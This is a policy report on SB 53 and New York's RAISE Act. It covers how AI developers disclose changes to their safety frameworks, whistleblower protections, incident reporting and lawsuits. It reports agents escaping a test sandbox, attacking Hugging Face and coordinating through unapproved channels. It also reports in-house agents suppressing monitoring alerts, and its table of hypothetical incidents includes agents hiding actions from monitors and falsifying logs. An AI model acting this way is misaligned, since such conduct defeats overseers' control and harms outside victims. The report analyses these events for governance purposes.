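The gap nearly disappears under the lenient rule, at 33% against 30%. Companies were therefore about as likely to leave out a weakening entirely as a strengthening. But when they weakened a promise, they were more likely to mention its subject without making the direction of the change clear. Google DeepMind, for example, used to define one danger threshold as AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. In September 2025 it replaced this with acceleration from "historical rates", and its announcement described the definitions as "sharpened".

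Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything. Staff who write a changelog may simply describe the new things they are proud of, but this would mislead readers as much as deliberate concealment would.

In a partly announced change in February 2026, Microsoft reduced how often it promised to discuss improvements to its framework, from every six months to at least every twelve. It wrote in its changelog that it was adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the EU's code both require a yearly review, so Microsoft may have had either in mind. Here, legal rules appear to have given a company a reason to promise less than it had promised voluntarily.

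### Silence before and after SB 53

The combined strict rate was 0.60 for the three pairs that ended before 1 January 2026 and 0.67 for the five that ended later. Developers might have been expected to explain their changes better from that date, because SB 53 requires large developers to justify material modifications.

Eight pairs are too few to show that the law made matters worse or that it had no effect. The two groups also include different companies, since Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the later one. Naver, a Korean developer, may not be subject to the law. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups. Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%.

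The comparison also leaves out four Anthropic revisions from 2026 for which the company published a *redline*, a copy with every edit marked. Zhu traced one of them in full and found only five material changes, all marked in the redline. Including that revision would barely change the later rate.

### How reliable the coding is

Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. Anthropic's Claude models produced the first pass, repeated it three times and recoded the disputed rows, and Zhu settled the disagreements using Zhu's own codebook. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and in which direction they went, but on whether a developer had announced a change, their agreement was too low, by the usual statistical standard, for even tentative conclusions.

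A review of the disputed rows lowered the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, but it lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, because many changes that had looked silent turned out to have a vague mention somewhere. The 64% figure is thus the more robust of the two, although it depends on treating a vague mention as no announcement. It also depends on how changes are counted, and when Zhu grouped them by section of the document, the strict rate fell to 49%. Nobody has applied the measure to standards in other industries, so it is unclear whether AI developers are unusually quiet.

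The models that coded the texts all come from Anthropic, one of the companies under study. Zhu released the texts, codes and scripts, so a skeptic can have people recode the sample.

### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes that lawmakers require developers to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens that commitment. SB 53 requires developers to explain why a framework changed. As the length of Anthropic's account suggests, a company can meet this requirement with a thoughtful essay about its new approach and still leave readers to find the individual changes themselves.

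A redline would technically meet the proposed duty, but it does not separate important edits from trivial ones or show whether a promise became stronger or weaker. The redline Zhu traced did not state the direction of two of its five changes. A list of changes that gave the direction of each would be more useful, and would also carry some legal risk for the company. A developer that labeled a weakened promise "clarified" might be making a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, which SB 53 forbids.

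The duty would have drawbacks. A list of 80 changes is tedious to read, and companies would argue about which ones are material. Some might write frameworks with fewer specific commitments so they have less to list next time. Still, the proposal only requires companies to disclose information, so New York's DIGIT office could plausibly consider it. Readers would learn how the frameworks' text had changed, but they would still need another way to learn what companies do in practice.

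### Watchdogs and reporters

The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs a tracker called AI Policy Watchtower that records changes to AI companies' published policies, including unannounced ones. The tracker does not calculate a rate or check its coding as Zhu does, but it is more useful to a reporter than a study that appears a year later because it records changes soon after they happen.

Such monitoring depends on people continuing to do it. Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib* collection checked 141 terms and policies of 48 generative-AI services twice a day, at first for a research project at Sciences Po's law school and later with volunteers. Its tracking ended on 1 December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect. Internet platforms also often change their terms with little or no direct notice to users, according to Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform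 policy update disclosures* (2026).

xAI published its first model card and its finished safety framework in August 2025, a month after Fortune criticized the company over Grok 4. The criticism may have prompted this, but xAI had also promised a framework at the Seoul summit, and California was close to passing SB 53. Nothing public shows that xAI tested Grok 4 differently because of the article.

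Outsiders have also compared developers' published promises with their conduct. One such comparison led to a complaint in 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a model.

The evidence that scrutiny changed practice is stronger where outsiders had inside access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Government testers in Britain and the United States also examined unreleased versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests. The testers found ways around the filters, and the companies used these findings to strengthen them. The companies chose to grant this access, which SB 53 does not require.

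### Employees and the late amendments

Employees can see how a company tests its models without needing its permission, so they are the most likely to know when practice falls short of its framework. California already barred employers from punishing employees who reported a violation of law to the authorities or a superior. But breaking a voluntary safety promise usually violated no law, so employees who reported it had little protection. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so any employee with reasonable cause to believe that their company skipped a promised test can now report that as a violation and be protected, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains.

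The narrower protection applies to dangers that don't involve breaking the law. Only "covered employees", whose jobs deal with critical safety incidents, can claim it, and the danger must come from a catastrophic risk. Someone who believed a lawful practice might kill 49 people would not qualify. The Institute for Law & AI thinks courts may have to decide who is covered, because "covered employees" could mean a small safety team or everyone who works on information security.

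*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), an investigation for the nonprofit newsroom San Francisco Public Press, found that amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 removed contractors, board members and most employees from the law's special whistleblower protection. Contractors matter because AI companies often hire them to attack models in search of weaknesses. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, told Winshell that the law would be "nowhere near good enough" if California never passed another AI safety measure.

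Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He argued that covering too many people would invite unfair use against the companies, and that their concerns about trade secrets were reasonable. Those concerns better explain limiting public disclosures than excluding contractors, because protected reports go to the Attorney General, federal authorities or people inside the company, and the state exempts the reports from public-records requests.

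SB 53 protects covered employees who report certain dangers before harm occurs, although Winshell's article lists it as giving no such protection. These employees may report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act, and neither requires anyone to have been hurt. Most of the incidents listed in the statute do require injury or death, but that list helps define which employees are covered, not what they may report. Employees need reasonable cause for their belief, and having to estimate that a new kind of system could harm more than 50 people in a single incident may still deter a cautious engineer from reporting.

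Other weaknesses in the Act's whistleblower protections are harder to dispute. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. An employee can also sue for damages and a court order, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* warns that the law's many qualifications will make lawsuits slow and expensive. The Act does not protect outside evaluators.

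SB 53's protected channels also do not include disclosure to the public. The law would not protect a letter like *A Right to Warn About Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees published in 2024. An employee's report can become public if the Attorney General sues. Otherwise, it would mainly appear anonymously in the yearly summary that the Attorney General must produce from 1 January 2027.

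New York's AI law has no whistleblower chapter, but the state's general employment law protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The Institute for Law & AI notes that this covers significant harm to even one person. An engineer in New York may therefore have broader protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law than an engineer in San Francisco, despite California's special whistleblower provisions.

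No employee appears to have publicly disclosed using SB 53's protections in the law's first year. That is weak evidence of how much people use them, since reports are confidential and a successful internal complaint might never become public. Distrust could also discourage reports. In a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, every respondent from a frontier company had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*. The respondents may be unusually wary, but their doubts have a basis in the law. The Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behavior, and the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in when nobody has broken a law.

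### Models used inside the company

Outsiders know least about models that developers use only in-house. These models may write code for the next model, generate its training data or run its safety tests, so a flaw could pass into later systems before any customer saw a product. The public gets no transparency report on such a model unless the developer releases it, and developers send their periodic risk summaries only to the state. CalMatters (2025) reported more generally that California's law does not give the public full visibility.

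Charnock and colleagues observe that SB 53 does not specify what facts about internal use a developer must disclose. They propose questions in four categories:

| Category | Examples of what developers would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research skill; share of internal computing that goes to these models |
| Usage | Tasks the models do; how long they run without human direction; share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews |
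| Safety mitigations | Monitoring in place; whether staff have tried to make a model fool its monitors |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how the company responds to worrying behavior |

The proposal covers models that do this sensitive work, including those available to customers. It would have developers report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

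Developers have reasons to resist giving these answers, which could reveal research plans to competitors. News that one company was shifting most of its computing to automated research could also push others to do the same, and detailed descriptions of monitoring might help a hacker or a misaligned model evade it. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing general summaries, delaying some details, and giving the rest to regulators or to outside experts under confidentiality agreements. Anthropic has already given METR internal materials about the risk that its models might sabotage its work, so confidential review is workable, at least when a company wants it.

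The paper argues that disclosure would improve internal safety practices but does not test the claim. Answers to its more specific questions would still let outsiders compare a company's practices over time. If human experts reviewed 400 of 1,000 changes to a training process in one quarter and 1,000 of 5,000 in the next, the company could truthfully announce that it had more than doubled its reviews, even though the share reviewed had fallen from 40% to 20%. A reader with both percentages could ask why the share fell.

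## Incident reports and who can learn from them

The share of changes that a human expert reviews describes how a safeguard normally works, while an incident shows where one failed. That lesson can be most useful to companies that weren't involved. Suppose one developer finds that its monitoring software recorded nothing at weekends, so an agent (a model that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself) worked unmonitored for two days. Other developers who hear about this can check their own software in an afternoon and fix the same fault before it causes them any harm.

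Other developers can learn from a failure only if the developer that had it notices it, finds the cause and tells somebody who passes it on. SB 53 and the RAISE Act specify in detail when a developer must report, but neither makes anyone responsible for passing the lesson to other developers.

### What happens to a report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the state's reporting form to cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York's form must cover the same points, according to a guide by IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry. Neither list includes the cause, the safeguard that failed or the repair. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but doesn't have to.

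In California, developers must report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, through an online portal that also accepts reports from the public. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review others. If an AI agent attacked a company's systems, the company could file a report, but the office would not have to review it.

The office or the Attorney General may then send a developer's report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or another state agency, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. That list does not include other developers, and the public cannot obtain the report through a records request. DIGIT will receive New York's reports within 72 hours. It may share them only with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General.

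Either office may also accept a suitable federal reporting rule in place of its own, if one is created. A developer that took this option would still have to send New York a copy of each federal report. SB 53 has no such requirement, so California might never receive the reports.

From 2027, California's office must send the Legislature and the Governor an anonymized annual summary, which is all the public will see of the reports. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity or public safety. As CalMatters pointed out, the public will not learn which models were involved. Engineers at other companies would care more about an incident's cause than the model's name, and the office could describe the cause without naming anyone. But the laws cover so few developers that a detailed description might identify the company anyway, and a cautious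 office may publish little more than a count. DIGIT has more room to publish details, because its summaries, due from 2028, must include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

California does not appear to have said how many reports it has received. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page, which links to the portal, does not include a figure. The first summary may include one, but a low number would be hard to interpret because it could mean either that little went wrong or that the definition excluded most of what did.

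### Hard cases

The table applies the statutory definition of a critical safety incident to seven invented events. The answers are the same in both states because the two laws define the term identically.

| Event | Must the developer report it? | Words that decide |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into another company's systems, injures nobody and does $5 million of damage | No | "causing death or bodily injury" |
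| The same break-in does $1.5 billion of damage | Yes, if the risk was foreseeable | "materialization of a catastrophic risk" |
| A model hides its actions from monitors in a test of whether it will deceive them | No | "designed to elicit this behavior" |
| A model hides its actions from monitors in a test of its hacking skill | Possibly | "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" |
| An in-house agent openly starts deleting backups and an engineer stops it | No | "deceptive techniques" |
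| The same agent falsifies a log to hide the deletions | Possibly | "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" |
| Spies copy a frontier model's weights and have not yet hurt anyone with them | No | "results in death or bodily injury" |

The deception has to be "against the frontier developer". The break-in in the first row, where an agent fools an outside company's login system, therefore does not have to be reported to the state unless the agent also misled its own developer.

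In the two "possibly" cases, the developer first decides whether the behavior demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and neither statute explains how to measure that. A company could argue that one falsified log demonstrates very little, while a critic could answer that no one will get a better warning. New York's reporting deadline starts running earlier, which makes delay harder to defend, but the event must still fit the same definition.

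California's office could also learn of a near miss in internal use from the confidential summaries of internal-use risk, since a thorough assessment would mention the deleted backups. But the developer decides what to assess.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter has its own definition of a critical safety incident, which covers a theft of model weights that causes only property damage. An employee's job could therefore include guarding against a theft that the employer would not have to report.

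The definition was broader while the bill was pending. A California State Senate press release from that time gave "loss of model control" as an example of what companies would report. Late amendments limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to a California Legislature analysis. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a later commentary, lists the requirement of death or bodily injury among these changes. Without that requirement, companies would have had to report any loss of control of a frontier model.

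### What each channel revealed about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models left the closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. They attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and tools, for about two and a half days. No one reported a physical injury.

SB 53 produced no public information about the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, on the San Francisco news site Mission Local). Even if OpenAI had filed a report, it would have been confidential.

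Snow's reading may not be the only possible one. The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to the deception category, and only to evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was measuring hacking. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that OpenAI later described its agents as able to "collaborate through unapproved channels". Someone could argue that this was a deceptive way around the company's controls, but an unapproved channel is not necessarily deceptive, and no court has considered the point.

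The victim, Hugging Face, detected the intrusion, shut it down and gave the first public account of it on 16 July, describing more than 17,000 automated actions. Its later interim technical report gave the authorities facts that OpenAI had not given them in any mandatory report, and state attorneys general drew on that report in their 4 August letter, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026).

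OpenAI's own publications explained why the attack happened. Days after Hugging Face's announcement, the company said that its models were responsible, and that it had been running a hacking test and had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking computers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI staff told a security conference in August that the agents had worked together through message boards. The company also published a technical report, and a spokesperson said OpenAI had been in contact with law enforcement.

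Outside investigators added an independent account, but OpenAI decided what they could see. According to Mission Local, they agreed not to examine whether the company had responded properly to what it knew, or when it had learned it.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. The complaint also made public OpenAI's admission to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI had not given the office full details of these events. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes the company's reply that it had been "extensive and transparent" in its response, had notified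 the organizations affected, and was facing a problem that every major lab has identified.

The Attorney General's office called the Hugging Face attack one of at least 80 "cyber incidents", but the admission concerns losses of control, and an agent that briefly ignored a limit might count as one even if it attacked nobody. A company that keeps careful records will also have more incidents to admit than one that doesn't. Still, if none of the 80 injured anyone, caused catastrophic damage or involved deception of the kind the statute describes, OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to report any of them.

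There is one hint that disclosure spread the lesson. Also in July, Anthropic said that its Claude models had broken out of their test environments and got into three outside organizations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Reading about a rival's failure might well have led Anthropic to search its own records for similar ones, though it may have found the breaches for unrelated reasons. Either way, the information reached other developers because companies published it.

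### Confidential or public

The Legislature kept the reports secret because they may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. This concern is serious because a precise account of how an agent got past a control is useful to attackers until every company with the same control has fixed it.

Confidentiality should also make reports more candid. An engineer who expects rivals, journalists and plaintiffs to read a report will probably let a lawyer write it, and the lawyer will remove the most useful details. But the two laws weaken this incentive, because the Attorney General can also receive the reports. An engineer who writes that the company skipped a monitoring step promised in its framework gives evidence to the official who can sue over it.

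Publishing incident reports lets other developers act on them and lets the people affected hold the company responsible. KQED notes that California makes hacked companies reveal data breaches, but no equivalent rule makes an AI developer reveal that its model did the hacking. SB 53 does not require the developer to tell the victim either. OpenAI says it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face, the victim.

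Helping other developers learn from an incident conflicts less than it seems to with keeping dangerous details from attackers, because the state can say which safeguard failed without explaining how to get around it. It could announce that one developer's monitoring took days to notice agents outside their test environment, and advise other developers to check their own monitoring. This would help rivals decide what to test but give attackers very little information. Neither law requires such a notice. OpenAI's decision to publish a technical report also suggests that a company can describe a grave failure publicly without, in its own judgment, creating too much danger.

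Confidential reports can still inform lawmakers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy. By that standard, the reporting system failed its first large test, because lawmakers learned about the Hugging Face attack much as everyone else did. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

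### A shorter deadline and a wider definition

In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November he released a four-person expert panel's recommendations, which include widening the range of incidents that companies must report and cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, CalMatters reported. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the Legislature on "full incident reporting".

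The shorter deadline would have made little difference in July. If it still ran from discovery, it would have started only when OpenAI learned of the attack, and the company told the public within days. A deadline matters more for a failure that a company would prefer to keep quiet. From January 2027, large developers will also have to report to New York within 72 hours, so California would require reports only about a day sooner than New York.

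Fast reporting also limits what the first report can include. After 48 hours a company may know that an agent escaped but not why. That is enough for the state to warn a victim or call the police, but developers that want to avoid the same failure need to know the cause, which may take weeks to find. They would probably learn more from a second report on the cause than from a faster first report.

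The wider definition would change more, depending on its wording. OpenAI, which had once fought SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Engadget reported that OpenAI wants developers to watch models during training and testing for behavior that could get past an outside organization's security and expose its confidential information. This proposal covers the Hugging Face attack, but not an agent that gets into an outside system and finds nothing confidential, or anything that happens entirely inside the company. It also concerns only monitoring, which does not by itself oblige a company to report what it finds.

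At the other extreme, a duty to report every loss of control would have brought the state more than 80 reports from OpenAI alone, many of them perhaps trivial. Singer and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the choices California still has to make. One workable compromise would be to require a report whenever an agent acts on systems its developer had not authorized it to use, even if it takes nothing and hurts no one. That would cover the July attack and an escape that an engineer stopped within minutes, but not a model that disobeyed an instruction inside its test environment.

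## Litigation risk from published commitments

If developers had to report more incidents, the Attorney General would learn of more cases in which a developer failed to follow its own framework. Such a failure can be illegal under SB 53, so a developer that fears being sued has a reason to keep its published promises even if no rater or reporter is paying attention.

### Grounds for a lawsuit

Several bodies of law can turn a published promise against the developer that made it, and they differ in who can use them.

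| Ground | Who can sue | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: breaking the framework | Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |
| SB 53: false or misleading statements | Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Unfair Competition Law | Public prosecutors; private parties who lost money or property | Injunctions and repayment, plus penalties if a prosecutor sues |
| Securities law | Investors and the federal regulator | Damages or penalties |
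| Negligence | Injured people and businesses | Damages |

Suppose a developer's framework promises to isolate every hacking test from the internet, but staff leave a connection open during one. SB 53 requires the company to comply with its framework, so it has broken the law even if no agent used the connection. On a plain reading, the good-faith exception wouldn't help, because it covers statements and the company's offense was a failure to act.

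Suppose the company's next transparency report falsely states that staff isolated every test. The exception might apply here. If a network scan had wrongly shown the connection as closed, the company could argue it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A company that never ran a scan would find that harder to argue.

A watchdog that discovered the open connection could complain to the Attorney General but could not collect a penalty under SB 53. More plaintiffs can sue under the state's general consumer-protection statute, the Unfair Competition Law. It bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a practice counts as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, whatever the company intended. A company could therefore violate the Unfair Competition Law through an honest mistake that SB 53 excuses. Because the law also bans unlawful practices, the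 Attorney General can use it to sue over a breach of another statute, possibly including SB 53. Whether a private plaintiff could use it to sue over a breach of SB 53 is unsettled, because SB 53 reserves its penalties for the state.

Securities law covers claims that a company makes to investors. The prospectus Anthropic filed in 2026 to sell shares to the public describes strict guardrails meant to block misuse of its models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If a safety claim in a prospectus turned out to be materially false, people who bought the shares could sue without proving that the company meant to mislead them. The prospectus also contains 93 pages of risk warnings, which make it harder for investors to claim they weren't warned. Courts often treat vague assurances, such as a statement that a company takes safety seriously,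 as too general to be misleading.

To prove negligence, a victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused an injury. A broken framework promise would be useful evidence, because the promise records what the company considered necessary, but a company that breaks its own rule is not automatically negligent. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reported that Anthropic told investors that legal doctrines built around human decisions remain unsettled when an automated system causes an injury.

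So far, plaintiffs claiming injury have relied more on companies' internal knowledge than on their published commitments. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) describes cases in which plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was manipulative.

Negligence law also deters least against the largest disasters, which are SB 53's main focus. If $200 billion in damages would bankrupt a company, it has nothing more to lose from a disaster that costs $2 trillion. Insurance may not fill the gap. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

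### Eight minutes of revenue

SB 53's maximum penalty is tiny for a company of Anthropic's size. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At that rate it takes in $67.2 billion a year, and the penalty for one violation is

$1 million / $67.2 billion = 0.0015%

At its annualized revenue, Anthropic would take in $1 million in about eight minutes, or in fifteen minutes based on the $35 billion it actually received in the twelve months to September. The Attorney General would have to prove 672 violations, each penalized at the maximum rate, to cost the company 1% of its annualized revenue. SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one violation, so a safeguard that staff left off every day for a month might count as one or as thirty.

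Other consequences of a lawsuit could cost far more. A judge could grant an *injunction*, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The order could require a developer to run hacking tests only on machines with no route to the internet, and to have an outside expert confirm this every month. This would directly change the developer's practice and amount to a safety standard for that one company, even though the state's AI law sets none.

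*Discovery* is the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Engineers' messages about a skipped test could become evidence, and once they became public, other plaintiffs, investors and reporters could use them too.

*Disgorgement* makes a company give up the profits it gained through misconduct. If a court ordered a company of Anthropic's size to give up profits equal to 0.1% of a year's revenue, the company would owe $67 million, 67 times the maximum penalty under SB 53. Courts may struggle to calculate the amount, though, because it is hard to tell how much of a model's profit came from one missing safeguard.

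### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that chief executive Sam Altman said was the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. For models at that level, the framework calls for safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards.

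OpenAI disputed this, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to the safety report it had published with the model. According to that report, the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that its internal experts agreed.

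Assuming that the safeguards were missing, whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on how one reads the framework and on what the model could do:

| Reading of the framework | Model lacks long-range autonomy | Model has long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| High cyber risk alone triggers the safeguards (The Midas Project) | Broken | Broken |
| High cyber risk triggers them only with long-range autonomy (OpenAI) | Kept | Broken |

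The Midas Project disputed both of OpenAI's premises. It argued that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led the world on tests of autonomous work, so the company could not show that the new one lacked autonomy. OpenAI concedes that it has no definitive way to measure autonomy and relies on proxies. The watchdog also argued that a company should clarify its own unclear rules before a release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said that OpenAI's rule did not look ambiguous to him.

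If the wording is ambiguous, a court would have to decide what the company promised. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but a safety framework isn't a contract, and no court has ruled on whether the same approach applies. If OpenAI's clarification in the safety report changed the rule instead of explaining it, and the change was material, SB 53 required the company to publish a revised framework with a justification.

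The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no enforcement action over the release appears to have become public since. The office may have accepted OpenAI's reading or had other priorities. There is also no public sign that OpenAI added the disputed safeguards because of the complaint.

Still, SB 53 allowed The Midas Project to accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, not only of hypocrisy. OpenAI had to defend its conduct as legal compliance, and in doing so it made public a condition that readers of the framework had disputed. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog, called the potential violation embarrassing because the law requires so little.

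### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which OpenAI's agents got into outside systems. It was the state's first big case over frontier AI safety, and its caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute but not SB 53.

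In the deception claim, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled the public by repeatedly assuring users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes, meaning closed environments strong enough to hold them. The state alleges that agents were escaping even before the attack. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) had made a similar criticism in an August letter, writing that OpenAI never confirmed that its "secure and isolated" test environment was secure or isolated.

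The opening paragraphs of California's complaint, which set out the state's theory, mention neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's published framework. In them, the state accuses the company of failing to follow "its own internal policies", which could include the framework but more naturally means rules that OpenAI did not publish. The suit is therefore good evidence that public assurances about safety can lead to a lawsuit, but not yet that commitments in a framework can. Disclosure laws can improve safety methods through litigation risk only if those commitments can also lead to lawsuits.

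SB 53 would have been poorly suited to this case. The office that receives incident reports had decided that the attack fell outside the reporting duty, and a claim that OpenAI broke its framework would have required the framework to include a specific promise about in-house testing. SB 53's penalties are also capped, whereas the Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law let a judge order changes.

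The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise, so California could have brought it even if OpenAI had published nothing about safety. A public nuisance is conduct that harms or endangers a whole community or a considerable number of people, and California argues that the danger of unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

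The state wants injunctions, the return of money gained through unfair competition, disgorgement, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total penalty depends heavily on what the court counts. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both named defendants, the penalties would come to

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which is less than the maximum for one violation of SB 53. If it instead counted each of a million customers who had received a misleading assurance, the same formula would give $5 billion. Both counts are hypothetical, and a judge could reject either.

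OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over an industry-wide problem. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that since July the company had, among other steps, published technical and independent reports, strengthened safeguards and created a system for identifying agents that act against instructions (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Pointing to other labs with the same problem is no defense to a charge of misleading the public, but it is a better argument against the nuisance claim, where a judge may ask whether any developer knows how to test such models safely. No court has ruled on the allegations.

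OpenAI promised two of those changes, more isolated test environments and quicker intervention, after the attack but before the suit. The suit can't have caused those promises, though the prospect of one may have helped prompt them. An injunction would make a lawsuit's effect easier to trace, since a judge would order specific changes on a specific date.

Bonta's investigators served a subpoena before suing OpenAI. According to the complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), they received public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that OpenAI had sent to outsiders. The investigation still produced the admission of more than 80 losses of control, which SB 53 had not brought to light. Now that a case is open, a judge can order OpenAI to produce more.

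The state also based part of its case on material OpenAI had chosen to publish. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cited an October report in which the company said that agents it used in-house had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, and a later research report that found more capable models are harder to supervise. Lawyers at other developers might see this as a reason not to publish such findings, but withholding them is also risky, because Bonta accused OpenAI of hiding the full extent of the problem as well.

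### When admitting danger creates risk

Four nonprofits, led by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies that month. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's statement that he sees about a 25% chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could permanently destroy humanity, and the passage on insurance in Anthropic's prospectus. The plaintiffs argue that companies that believe these things but have no realistic plan to prevent harm are acting unlawfully.

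The suit faces obstacles that the Attorney General's does not. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which is difficult for groups worried mainly about future catastrophes. A judge may also hesitate to decide how a whole industry should develop its products.

If courts accept the argument anyway, a developer could be sued both for understating danger and for acknowledging it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, so plaintiffs would regularly have new acknowledgments to cite. A careful company might respond by assessing the risk as lower or describing it more blandly.

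### The price of a precise promise

A simple calculation shows when the threat of a lawsuit improves a developer's testing and when it only makes the promises vaguer. A precise promise is worth making if

benefit > cost of keeping it + (chance of breaking it × chance of a suit × cost of the suit)

Suppose a developer could promise that outside experts will test every model for six weeks before release. The promise would reassure customers and raise the company's ratings, benefits it values at $500,000 a year. Without extra effort, the company has a 20% chance of missing the target at least once in a given year, because release dates slip. If it misses, there is a 25% chance that someone notices and the Attorney General sues.

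If the only cost were SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation, the expected cost would be 0.2 × 0.25 × $1 million = $50,000. The company would make the promise and could afford to break it occasionally. If legal fees, discovery and an injunction raised the cost of a suit to $40 million, the expected cost would be $2 million, four times the benefit.

The company then has three options:

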